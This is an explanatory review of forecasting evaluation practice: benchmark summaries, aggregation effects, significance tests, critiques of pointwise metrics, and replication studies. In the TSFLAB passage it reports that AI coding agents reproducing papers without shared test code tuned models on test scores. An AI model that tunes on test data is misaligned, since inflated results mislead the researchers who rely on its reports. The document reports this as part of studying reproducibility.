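| Toto-1.0 | 66.6% | 5 | 28.2% | 5 |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 6 | 29.8% | 4 |

TabPFN-TS wins less often than FlowState but reduces the error by more on average. It can use additional inputs known in advance, such as planned promotions, which may give it large gains on the tasks that include them.

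The conflict between win rate and skill score is sharper for the two classical methods AutoETS and AutoTheta on fev-bench's probabilistic metric. AutoETS has the higher win rate (33.0% against 27.9%), but its skill score is −26.8%, while AutoTheta's is 5.5%. AutoETS evidently fails badly on some tasks, which a ranking by wins does not show.

Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one near-perfect result doesn't dominate the geometric mean. A single ratio of 0.01 in place of 1 lowers the geometric mean by about 4.5% over 100 tasks, but by 68% over four datasets.

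Averages are also comparable only if every model has a score on every task. When a model crashes or runs out of time, *fev-bench* uses the seasonal naive score instead. When a pretrained model has seen some of a task's data in training, it receives the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This happens to Moirai-2.0 on 28% of the tasks, so its overall score partly reflects Chronos-Bolt's performance. When Shchur and colleagues excluded Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that at least one other model had seen in training, the order of the remaining models did not change.

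They also tested whether the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. On the probabilistic metric, giving each of seven domains the same total weight left the order almost unchanged. Giving each group of sampling frequencies the same weight kept the top four in place, but an ensemble of statistical methods overtook TFT, a neural network, with a win rate of 52.7% against 45.5%. With equal weights for all tasks, TFT had led by 51.4% to 45.5%.

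*WhatIf-Bench* uses the same two summaries but measures skill against the plain naive forecast, so a skill score of 30% there does not mean the same as 30% on fev-bench.

### One market total or 1,887 customers

Even with a single dataset, a researcher has to decide whether to add the series together before scoring or to score each one and average the results. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, by Islam and Mohammed (2026), shows how much this choice can matter. They work for Field Nation, which connects businesses with technicians for on-site work, and forecast the monthly value of completed jobs. Their records cover 67 months and 5,779 customers, of whom 1,887 had enough history to be scored.

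The comparison covers 24 forecasting methods and a plain seasonal naive forecast. The 24 include classical models, neural networks, six pretrained models and the company's production baseline, which takes the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent momentum.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series scored | 1 | 1,887 |
| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
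| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Metric for the ranking | WAPE | RMSSE |
| Place of the production baseline | 2nd | 23rd |
| Methods significantly better than the baseline | 0 | 19 |

The two columns differ in more than the level of aggregation, so Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and eight origins in both. The baseline again ranked second on the market total, and it ranked 17th for individual customers. Ranking the market total by RMSSE moved the baseline up to first, so the metric did not explain the difference either. Large customers count for more in the total, but weighting each customer by sales volume moved the baseline only from 23rd to 20th of 25.

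Customers' ups and downs largely cancel when their sales are added together. In a typical month the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's sales move by 32%. The total is a smooth seasonal series that even a simple rule can forecast well, but individual customers' sales are too irregular for last year's value to be a good guide.

Islam and Mohammed then covered the range between the two extremes. They sorted all the customers by size, divided them into groups, and scored forecasts of each group's total.

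| Groups | Customers per group | Baseline's place of 19, by median WAPE | Baseline's place of 19, by average rank | Groups with smooth demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 12 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 27% |

Most of the drop happens between one group and five, although each of the five groups contains more than a thousand customers. With random groups, the drop was more gradual, with places of 2, 6, 10, 15 and 16 by median WAPE. Each random group contains some large customers, whereas sorting by size puts the small, irregular ones together.

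The baseline's rank on the market total is uncertain, ranging from first to fifth depending on the metric and the forecast origins, because a single series provides few forecasts to average. Its drop to the lower part of the table is much larger than this uncertainty.

The best model for individual customers also depends on the averaging method. DeepAR, a neural network, has the lowest mean RMSSE (0.806). TimesFM 2.5 has the lowest median RMSSE, and IMAPA, a method for intermittent demand, has the best average rank. DeepAR needs more history than some customers have, so its mean covers 10,341 combinations of customer and origin instead of 11,516. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers by demand pattern, DeepAR led two of the four classes, N-HiTS led for smooth demand, and IMAPA led for intermittent demand.

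#### The same test on public data

Because the company's data are private, Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on the M5 data, which record sales of individual products in ten Walmart stores. They compared a similar baseline with six simple methods. The baseline ranked first of the seven on the market total and store totals, but last on the roughly 30,000 series for single products in single stores.

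They then added five pretrained models. FlowState ranked first on the market total, where the baseline fell to second of twelve. The baseline remained last for individual products, where a form of exponential smoothing was best. The pretrained models may have been trained on the M5 data.

The effect was weaker on a third dataset, 304 monthly series of tourist nights in Australia. The baseline again fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods significantly outperformed it on the individual series. These series are already smooth, so adding them together cancels less irregular variation.

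Simple methods do not always do best on totals. In the M5 competition, the leading models beat the benchmarks by the widest margin at the highest levels of aggregation and by only a few percent on individual products. Islam and Mohammed attribute the difference to the choice of competitors, since the competition included strong models trained on all the series together.

#### Pooled errors and mixed denominators

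The number of forecast errors in a significance test also depends on the level of aggregation. For the market total, Islam and Mohammed ran a Diebold–Mariano test on 126 errors and found no method significantly better than the baseline. For individual customers, they used 66,068 errors and found 19 methods that were. With that many errors, a test can detect differences too small to matter in practice.

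Errors for different customers in the same month are also not independent, because one economic shock can affect all of them. To account for this, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences over customers within each month, which left 25 values per comparison. All 19 methods remained significantly better, so the result does not depend on treating customers as independent.

The test can also contradict the ranking. LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, has a lower mean RMSSE than the baseline (0.908 against 1.090). But the test found LightGBM significantly worse, because the test compares pooled absolute errors instead of averages of scaled squared errors.

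Islam and Mohammed also describe an error in their first analysis. For each customer, the company uses a selection rule that scores the methods at earlier origins and averages the forecasts of the best three. In the first analysis, this rule did much worse than always using the production baseline. They had divided the rule's RMSE by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, but every other method's RMSE by the seasonal naive forecast's RMSE.

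MAE never exceeds RMSE, so dividing by MAE instead of RMSE made the rule's scores too high. For example, if the naive errors for a customer are 0, 0, 0 and 100, their MAE is 25 and RMSE is 50, so the mistake doubles the score. With the correct denominator, the rule had a mean RMSSE of 0.724, against 0.946 for the baseline and 0.540 for choosing the best single method each time with hindsight. Scoring single methods and combinations with the same code would prevent this mistake.

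## How much evidence a win on every metric gives

A paper that reports RMSE, MAE, SMAPE and R² on seven datasets at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps makes 4 × 7 × 4 = 112 comparisons with each baseline. If these were 112 independent coin flips, a model no better than the baseline would win them all about once in 5 × 10³³ attempts. But the comparisons are far from independent, and winning all 112 gives about as much evidence as winning seven coin flips (one per dataset), or fewer.

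### One set of errors behind many comparisons

All four metrics summarise the same forecast errors. On a single test set, the model with the lowest RMSE always has the highest R², so 28 of the 112 comparisons add no evidence. MAE and SMAPE can disagree with RMSE, but a model with mostly smaller errors will usually win on all four metrics.

The test windows also overlap. An ETTh1 score at the 96-step horizon is computed from nearly 1.9 million errors, but these come from only 20,160 actual values, because the model forecasts most values 96 times, from successive origins. One unusual week therefore affects every window that includes any part of it. Only 30 windows of 96 hours, or four of 720 hours, fit into the test period without overlapping.

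The four horizons share the same test months. Researchers usually train a separate copy of the model for each horizon, but the copies have the same architecture and training data, so they tend to win or lose together. For example, *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) includes a table of three unnamed methods from 2025. On ETTm1, method A has the lowest MSE at all four horizons and method B has the lowest MAE at all four. On ETTm2, method B has the lowest MSE and MAE at every horizon, so the 16 comparisons contain only three distinct results.

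The number of datasets is a better measure of the evidence than the number of cells in the results table. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) treats each dataset as one observation, however many test samples it contains.

### The sign test

The sign test needs only the number of datasets on which one model beats another. If the models are equally good, each should win a given dataset with probability ½. For w wins on N datasets, where w is more than half of N, the p-value is

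p = 2 · [C(N, w) + C(N, w + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k datasets out of N. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, between equally good models. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. Seven wins out of seven give p = 2/128 = 0.016, and six out of seven give 0.125.

The test assumes that the datasets are independent. The four ETT datasets come from two transformers in the same province, so a cautious reader would merge them into one. A model that wins on every dataset then has four wins out of four, and p = 2/16 = 0.125. Counting each transformer as one dataset gives five wins out of five and p = 0.063.

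The table applies the test to the MSE scores that Niu and colleagues published for PhaseFormer. Demšar's rule is to split ties evenly between the two models and ignore one if the number of ties is odd, so the single ties here are not counted.

| Baseline | PhaseFormer's wins, losses and ties | p, seven datasets | p, ETT merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 7, 0, 0 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| TimeBase | 6, 0, 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
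| SparseTSF | 6, 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| FITS | 6, 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| PatchTST | 5, 1, 1 | 0.219 | 0.25 |

Running five tests raises the chance that at least one is significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01 here, and none of the five results passes. With seven datasets the smallest possible p-value is 0.016, so even a model that wins on all seven fails the corrected test if it is compared with more than three baselines.

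The sign test also ignores the size of each win. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two models. It ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. PhaseFormer's only loss to SparseTSF, by 0.001 on ETTh2, is the smallest of the seven differences, so the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.031, compared with 0.125 for the sign test. Like the sign test, the Wilcoxon test requires independent datasets and can't give a p-value below 0.016 on seven of them.

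Some researchers count a win on a dataset only if the difference there is statistically significant. Demšar objects that this rule would discard overwhelming evidence if one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 datasets but never significantly.

### The Friedman test and the Nemenyi critical difference

The Friedman test compares several models at once by their average ranks. For k models on N datasets, with R for a model's average rank and the sum running over the models, the test statistic is

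χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [Σ R² − k(k + 1)²/4]

A large value means that the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, but not which models differ. For that, the Nemenyi test uses a critical difference (CD):

CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least the critical difference (CD) apart. The constant q depends on the number of models and corrects for comparing every pair of them. For five models at the 5% level, q is 2.728, so on seven datasets CD is 2.728 · √(30/42) = 2.3. Average ranks lie between 1 and 5, so a model that comes first on every dataset differs significantly only from models with an average rank of 3.3 or worse.

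The PhaseFormer table has six models, for which q is 2.850.

| Model | Average rank, seven datasets | Average rank, ETT merged |
|---|---|---|
| PhaseFormer | 1.57 | 1.13 |
| PatchTST | 2.93 | 3.13 |
| TimeBase | 3.36 | 3.50 |
| SparseTSF | 4.29 | 4.50 |
| FITS | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| iTransformer | 4.57 | 3.75 |
| Critical difference | 2.85 | 3.77 |

The Friedman statistic on seven datasets is 12.9, above the usual threshold of 11.1 for six models. By the Nemenyi test, PhaseFormer is significantly better than only one model, iTransformer. If the four ETT datasets count as one, that model is FITS instead. PhaseFormer is not significantly better than PatchTST or TimeBase in either case.

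A paper that introduces one new model doesn't need to compare the baselines with one another. The Bonferroni–Dunn test uses the same formula with a smaller q, because it covers only the comparisons with the new model. This lowers CD to 2.58 on seven datasets, so PhaseFormer's advantage over SparseTSF and FITS also becomes significant. Demšar recommends this test when researchers decide in advance to ask whether a new method improves on existing ones.

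#### Verdicts that depend on the other models

Average ranks depend on which models are in the comparison. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) show in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that findings of statistical significance do too. They used published accuracies of time series classifiers, which assign a label to a whole series, on 108 datasets. When they replaced one weak classifier, ResNet, with another, STSF, DrCIF overtook InceptionTime in average rank and the difference between the two became significant, although the accuracies of DrCIF and InceptionTime had not changed. Adding a weakened copy of a model had a similar effect, because the original beats its copy on most datasets.

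The significance result changed because the Wilcoxon tests used the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's and sets thresholds that depend on all the p-values in the comparison. In a further experiment, four classifiers stayed fixed and four more were added from a pool of 19. The 3,876 possible additions produced four patterns of significance among the original four classifiers, and the most common pattern appeared in only 48% of cases.

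They propose a grid that compares each pair of models separately, showing the mean difference, the wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. They would treat the p-value as a description of the benchmark results, not a prediction for new data, because researchers develop their models on the same benchmark. This caution matters even more in long-term forecasting, where most papers reuse the same few datasets. Without the correction, though, a model compared with 20 equally good baselines would look significantly different from about one of them by luck at the 0.05 level.

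Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between models. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) accounts for these gaps by multiplying each rank by a weight that grows as a model's score approaches the worst score on that dataset. In one of the paper's invented examples, method A scores 0.95 against B's 0.50 on 20 datasets, and B scores 0.95 against A's 0.94 on another 20. The two methods tie on ordinary ranks, but A wins on weighted ranks. However, the weights depend on the worst model in the comparison, so adding one very poor model moves the weights of all the others towards 1 and makes their weighted ranks close to ordinary ranks.

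Ranking individual series instead of datasets lowers the critical difference. For five models, it is 2.3 with seven datasets but 0.21 if each of the 862 Traffic sensors counts separately. When there are many series, Hewamalage and colleagues regard the significance of small differences as a sign that the results are reliable. This holds only to the extent that the series are independent, and sensors on the same roads share holidays, weather and accidents. Even a significant result on these sensors would not show how well the models forecast electricity demand.

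### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts of the same series. For each time t, the researcher computes the loss difference

d(t) = L(e₁(t)) − L(e₂(t))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two forecasts' errors and L is the squared or absolute error. If the forecasts are equally accurate, d has an expected value of zero. With T loss differences and their mean d̄, the statistic is

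DM = √T · d̄ / ω, where ω² = γ(0) + 2 · [γ(1) + … + γ(h − 1)]

Here γ(j) is the covariance between loss differences j steps apart, and h is the horizon. In large samples, a test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The covariances matter because overlapping forecasts have correlated errors. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, applies this correction because its multi-step forecasts overlap.

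In small samples the test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the usual correction, which multiplies DM by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and takes the threshold from a t-distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For one-step forecasts on 966 days the factor is 0.9995 and makes no difference. For 16 forecasts six steps ahead it is 0.66. On ETTh1, it is 0.97 at the 96-step horizon and 0.67 at 720 steps, despite 2,161 test windows.

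#### How many errors to pool

Treating correlated errors as independent can make almost any gap between models look statistically significant. Suppose two models differ in MSE by 0.004, or about 1%, on ETTh1 at the 96-step horizon. Suppose the differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 1.9 million errors, and their window averages have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Treated as independent | Number | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
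|---|---|---|---|
| Single errors | 1,871,520 | 0.0004 | 10.9 |
| Non-overlapping windows | 30 | 0.0091 | 0.4 |

The first row looks conclusive, and the second gives no evidence of a difference. It is safer to average the loss differences within each time step or window and then test the resulting single series. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) does this by month, as Islam and Mohammed did for their customers. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions a later version of the test for forecasts at several horizons together.

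#### Where the test fails

The estimate of ω² can be negative, which leaves DM undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano originally advised treating a negative estimate as zero, which automatically counts the difference as significant. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse found that a different estimator, from Coroneo and Iacone, worked best. At the 720-step horizon, ETTh1 has only three times as many windows as steps, about the same ratio as 16 forecasts six steps ahead, so negative estimates are likely there too.

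The test also assumes that the loss differences are only weakly related over time. This assumption often fails when one of the forecasts is a naive benchmark with long runs of similar errors. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated runs of 50 forecasts in which part of the benchmark's error carries over from one step to the next. When 90% of it carried over, the test found a difference between equally accurate forecasts in 11% to 35% of runs instead of the intended 5%, depending on how ω² was estimated.

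The test also became worse at detecting real differences. With one common setting, it detected a real gap in 87% of runs without carry-over and in 16% of runs with 80% carry-over. At 80%, it also indicated a gap in 15% of runs where none existed, so its result gave almost no information about whether a gap was real. Coroneo and Iacone saw the effect in forecasts of euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, a simple autoregressive model had a mean squared error of 0.14, compared with 1.42 for a constant forecast of 2%. They report that the test can still fail to reject equal accuracy at short horizons.

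Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the gap between two models changes over time, the standard test becomes too cautious and can miss real differences. This could easily happen if one model's advantage is larger in winter than in summer.

Diebold later objected to the common practice of comparing models with the Diebold–Mariano test. According to *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, he and Mariano intended it for comparing forecasts. A significant result on ETTh1 means that one set of forecasts was more accurate in those four months. It doesn't show that the model would still be more accurate after retraining or on another electricity transformer.

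### Significance and the size of the gap

A non-significant result is not evidence that two models are equally good. For their averaged S&P 500 forecasts, Sitaula and Opitz report DM values of 1.35 for the LSTMs and 1.15 for the RNNs over 966 days, both in favour of the naive forecast. They attribute the lack of significance to low statistical power rather than equal accuracy. The LSTMs' squared error was 2.8% higher than the naive forecast's, and a DM value of 1.35 implies a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% lower to 6.9% higher. If the gap stayed the same, it would become significant with about 2,000 trading days of forecasts, or eight years.

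A significant result can also be too small to matter. In the classification results of Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, H-InceptionTime's average accuracy is 0.0033 higher than InceptionTime's (p = 0.049), and ROCKET's is 0.0041 higher (p = 0.155). A table that marked only significant wins would highlight the smaller gain.

A 1% gap in MSE is a 0.5% gap in RMSE. If the canteen's model improved by that much, its RMSE would fall from 2.28 to 2.27 lunches, and the manager would cook the same number of meals. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work on the M5 competition data in which simple methods could outperform sophisticated ones when the researchers scored the resulting stock decisions instead of the forecasts. They conclude that a small gain in accuracy may not benefit the business.

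#### Spread between training runs

A 1% gap can also be smaller than the variation between training runs of the same network. In the S&P 500 study, the RMSE of the best one-layer LSTM had a standard deviation of about 1% of its mean over 30 runs, which corresponds to about 2% in MSE. For two models that both vary this much, the table shows how far apart their average scores must be for the difference to be significant in a t-test.

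| Runs per model | Gap needed in RMSE | Gap needed in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With three runs, a common number, a 1% gap in MSE between two such models would be well within the variation between runs. Networks on other datasets may vary much less, so each paper needs its own estimate of the spread. A reader can repeat this calculation from the mean, the standard deviation and the number of runs, but not from the best run alone, because the best score tends to improve with more attempts.

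More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from training. A hundred runs on ETTh1 still share the same four test months.

#### An interval for the gap

An interval for the difference between two models' errors is more useful than a separate interval for each model, because a hard test period raises both errors and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect. Across datasets, a researcher can take the ratio of the two errors on each dataset, compute the mean and standard error of the logarithms of these ratios, and convert the result back to a percentage.

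| PhaseFormer's MSE relative to PatchTST's | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets | 1.9% lower | 3.9% lower to 0.1% higher |
| ETT merged, four datasets | 2.2% lower | 5.8% lower to 1.4% higher |

These intervals assume that the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, and four or seven values are too few to check this. Demšar warns against using the t-test on small collections of datasets for this reason. Even so, the intervals are more informative than a bold number, since they show that PhaseFormer is probably a little more accurate than PatchTST on data like these and that a large advantage is unlikely.

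### The case against average pointwise error

A model can win by a significant and sizeable margin on a metric that doesn't measure what users need. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that long-term forecasting has become a competition to lower average pointwise errors, which compare each forecast value with the actual value at the same time step. They question what a model has truly improved when it reduces MSE by 0.003, because many users need the direction of a trend, a consistent seasonal pattern or a warning of a change, and a lower average error doesn't guarantee any of these.

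Suppose a district's electricity demand spikes 10 megawatts above base load for one hour of the day and stays at base load for the other 23. One model forecasts a spike of the right size, but an hour late. Another forecasts no spike.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | SMAPE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike one hour late | 0.83 | 2.89 | 16.7% | −1.09 |
| No spike | **0.42** | **2.04** | **8.3%** | **−0.04** |

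The late forecast is penalized twice, once for missing the actual spike and once for predicting a spike later, when none occurred. The flat forecast scores better on all four metrics, but only the late one would lead a grid operator to prepare extra capacity.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto would judge forecasts along three dimensions:

- Statistical fidelity, the closeness to the actual values, measured with scaled errors such as MASE and with scores for probabilistic forecasts.
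- Structural coherence, meaning whether a forecast preserves the trend and seasonality and copes with sudden changes. They suggest measuring properties such as the strength of the seasonal pattern in the forecasts themselves.
- Decision-level relevance, or how useful the forecast is for a task such as planning operations or detecting anomalies.

They also want researchers to show errors window by window. They plotted DLinear's best, worst and most typical windows for the oil temperature in ETTm2, and forecast quality varied widely, which a single average doesn't show. Plots like these could show whether a model's lead comes from most windows or from a few unusual ones.

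Their position paper does not test whether the new dimensions would rank models differently or better. Structural measures can also miss errors. A forecast with a perfect daily cycle shifted by twelve hours has the right seasonal strength but is wrong at every peak. The paper also suggests that a smooth forecast that ignores outliers may be preferable to one that follows them. That may be true for an investor who wants the trend, but Sitaula and Opitz list smoothing the actual prices before scoring as a practice that makes weak stock forecasts look accurate.

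### The case for pointwise metrics

Anyone with the forecasts and actual values can compute MAE or RMSE in one line of code, and groups that score the same forecasts in the same way get the same number. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto accept that standard benchmarks have made results easier to compare, and they want to supplement average errors rather than replace them.

Decision-based scores are harder to use as a common standard. Hewamalage and colleagues agree that accuracy should ideally reflect the costs of the decisions that follow, but note that this requires complex loss functions that differ for each business. The cost of holding stock, for example, depends on storage prices, delivery times and the penalty for running out, and researchers who set these values themselves could choose ones that favour their model.

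More measures also create more chances to win by luck. If two equally good models are compared on ten independent diagnostics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Pointwise metrics limit authors' freedom to choose favourable measures because every paper uses the same few, but authors can still choose favourable datasets, as Roque and colleagues showed.

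Competition organisers can avoid much of the conflict by fixing the decision and its costs before anyone submits a forecast. For example, the organisers of a benchmark for grid operators could announce the price of reserve power and the penalty for a shortage, then report the resulting cost beside the RMSE. Researchers writing a single paper can't commit themselves so easily, but they can take the costs from an earlier study instead of setting their own.

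## How often published comparisons hold up when repeated

Researchers can check a published comparison by reproducing it, which means getting the same numbers from the same set-up, or by replicating it, which means reaching the same conclusion, usually the same ranking of models, with a new set-up or new data. A comparison that can be reproduced may still fail to replicate, because the gaps between models are often smaller than the differences between two careful runs of the same model.

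Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) retested eight models on 14 datasets in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, training about 5,000 networks to tune them. The 2025 preprint, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, covers five models and compares their new scores with those in the original papers. The table gives the average MSE on the four ETT datasets.

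| Model | Published MSE | MSE in the retest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.370 | 0.378 | +2% |
| PatchTST | 0.338 | **0.336** | −1% |
| iTransformer | 0.383 | 0.344 | −10% |
| TimeMixer | **0.333** | 0.349 | +5% |
| TimeXer | 0.363 | 0.346 | −5% |

All five new scores are within about 10% of the published ones, but TimeMixer drops from first place to fourth and iTransformer rises from last to second. The published scores come from separate papers with slightly different set-ups, so they were never a fair basis for ranking the models.

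### Running the original code again

Published results are easiest to repeat when the code is public. TS2Vec (Yue et al., 2022) is a network that converts time series into lists of numbers, which a simpler model can use to classify the series, forecast them or detect anomalies. In *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*, Feofanov, Tai et al. (2026) ran the released code unchanged, but with newer software libraries, and compared 16 headline results with the published ones. Fifteen were within 5% of the published values, and thirteen were within 3%. The four forecasting scores were all within 2%.

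| Result | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting single series, average MSE | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| Forecasting several series together, average MSE | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Classification accuracy on 29 datasets | 0.712 | 0.706 |
| Average rank on the same 29 datasets | 2.40 | 2.78 |
| Lead in average rank over T-Loss, a rival method | 0.72 | 0.26 |

The only result outside the 5% limit was the average rank on the 29 classification datasets, which worsened by 15.7%. Accuracy fell by just 0.9%, but the six methods are so close that small changes in accuracy alter their ranks. Three datasets account for 8 of the 11 places TS2Vec lost, and its accuracy changed by less than 0.02 on each. TS2Vec still ranks first, with about a third of its former lead. Feofanov and colleagues did not rerun the other methods, so the ranking compares new TS2Vec scores with the others' published ones. If newer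 software would also have lowered the other methods' scores slightly, rerunning them would restore part of the lost lead.

They also retrained TS2Vec on each of 128 other classification datasets and got an average accuracy of 82.10%, compared with 82.87% in the original paper. This small gap determines whether their own new model, which scores 83.32%, counts as a significant improvement. The new model is more accurate than the retrained TS2Vec on 71 datasets and less accurate on 46, which is a significant difference (p = 0.02). Compared with the published TS2Vec results, it is more accurate on 62 datasets and less accurate on 56, which is not significant (p = 0.43).

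The new accuracy was more than 5 percentage points below the published one on eight of the 128 datasets, and more than 5 points above it on none. Feofanov and colleagues repeated these eight with four more random seeds. On six of them, the published accuracy was at least as high as the best of the five new runs. This looks like the effect of reporting a lucky run, but the pattern is exaggerated because they chose the eight datasets for their low accuracy in the first rerun. They attribute the small overall shortfall to the change of software and hardware.

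### Rebuilding a model from its paper

In *TSFLAB*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a code link in only about one in five of 1,707 forecasting preprints since 2020. Anyone checking the others has to write the model from its description.

Shen and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce published results. They chose four papers from June 2026 or later without official code, each with results on ETTh1 and Traffic at four horizons. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Luna, tried to reproduce each paper three times, with four hours and one graphics processor per attempt. This gave 96 results to compare with the published MSE (4 papers × 3 attempts × 2 datasets × 4 horizons).

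The agents worked in four set-ups. One was TSFLab, a collection of forecasting models, datasets, instructions and test code that Shen and colleagues built for agents. Two were existing forecasting codebases, TSLib and TFB, and in the fourth the agents started from an empty directory. With TSFLab, 73% of the 96 results came within 10% of the published MSE, compared with 21% to 46% in the other three set-ups.

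These percentages mix faults in the papers with failures of the agents, so they do not measure how many of the papers are wrong. The four papers were the same in every set-up, so the difference between 21% and 73% must come from the agents and their tools. Two reviewing agents, with a third to settle disagreements, checked whether each attempt followed the protocol. All 12 attempts with TSFLab passed, compared with 10 with TSLib, 7 with TFB and 8 with no codebase. When Shen and colleagues removed the written guidance from TSFLab, only 3 of 12 passed, and every rejected attempt had split ETTh1 at the wrong dates. When they removed the shared test code, agents tuned models on test scores or averaged batch errors incorrectly.

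The papers also left out training details. One did not give its batch size, and another omitted the optimiser and the training schedule. A third listed the settings that were tried but not the ones chosen, and the fourth omitted the learning rate and the weight of its new loss term. An agent that filled these gaps with reasonable guesses could follow the protocol and still miss the published score. This probably explains some of the 27% of results that fell outside the limit with TSFLab, though errors in the agents' model code or in the papers could explain others.

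A tolerance of 10% is also wide compared with the gaps in a typical results table. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues, the six models' scores on Weather range from 0.223 to 0.243, a difference of 9%. A new version of the best model could therefore come within 10% of its published score and still rank last.

The sample is small and selective. Shen and colleagues kept only papers that described training in enough detail and whose models could be trained for all four horizons in under an hour. Papers with slower models or vaguer descriptions would probably be harder to reproduce, and papers with public code should be easier.

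### Five leading models under one protocol

In a 2025 preprint, Brigato and colleagues mainly tested whether the strong published results of five models could be replicated. One of the models, TimeMixer, had consistently ranked first in an earlier comparison. They used the four ETT datasets, Electricity, Weather, Exchange and seven larger datasets on subjects such as air quality, rainfall, pedestrian counts and brain activity.

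Brigato and colleagues tuned each model's look-back window (96, 192, 336 or 720 steps), learning rate, number of layers and width separately for each dataset. They trained more than 3,500 networks, about 50 for each combination of model and dataset. They then averaged the tuned models' scores over three random seeds and the usual four horizons.

| Model | Datasets won | Average rank | Average MSE, 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery | Without MotorImagery and Exchange |
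|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 3 | 3.21 | 0.797 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| PatchTST | 3 | **2.93** | 0.738 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| iTransformer | 2 | **2.93** | **0.570** | **0.483** | 0.465 |
| TimeMixer | 3 | 3.00 | 2,408 | 2,593 | **0.462** |
| TimeXer | 3 | **2.93** | 0.712 | 0.486 | 0.469 |

The datasets won and the last two columns are calculated from the preprint's full results. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3, and the five actual averages lie between 2.93 and 3.21. Every pair of models split the wins on the 14 datasets 7 to 7 or 8 to 6. An 8 to 6 split has a p-value of 0.79 in a sign test.

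The preprint also contains copying errors. Its Electricity scores for the 192-step horizon are identical to its Weather scores, and TimeMixer's average on Electricity matches its average on ETTm2. The average ranks are consistent with the correct values, and the table above uses TimeMixer's correct Electricity score of 0.156, which appears elsewhere in the preprint.

#### Removing a dataset, a horizon or a model

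The average MSE depends heavily on two datasets. On MotorImagery, a brain-signal dataset with 64 channels, iTransformer has an MSE of 1.69 and the other four models have between 3.65 and 4.59. iTransformer's average is 20% below TimeXer's when MotorImagery is included, but the gap is 0.6% when it is left out. According to the preprint, the differences in average score depend solely on MotorImagery.

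TimeMixer's average of 2,408 comes from its results on Exchange. At the 336-step horizon, its three runs had an average MSE of 134,815, although the best run scored 1.58, so at least one run failed badly. Without MotorImagery and Exchange, TimeMixer moves from last place to first. Roque and colleagues also found that rankings depend on which datasets are included when they compared 13 models on different subsets.

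Removing a single horizon can also change the winner. The next table averages the MSE on Exchange over different sets of horizons, without TimeMixer.

| Horizons averaged | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96, 192, 336 and 720 | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.700 | **0.697** |
| 96, 192 and 720 | **0.297** | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| 96, 192 and 336 | 0.845 | 0.479 | **0.386** | 0.442 |

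DLinear ranks last of the four over all horizons, but first by a wide margin without the 336-step horizon. Its MSE is 2.21 at 336 steps and only 0.57 at 720. Exchange rates should be harder to forecast further ahead, so the tuning probably picked poor settings for the 336-step model. At 96 steps, all five models score worse (0.093 to 0.107) than repeating the last value, which Ait Yahia and colleagues found gives 0.081.

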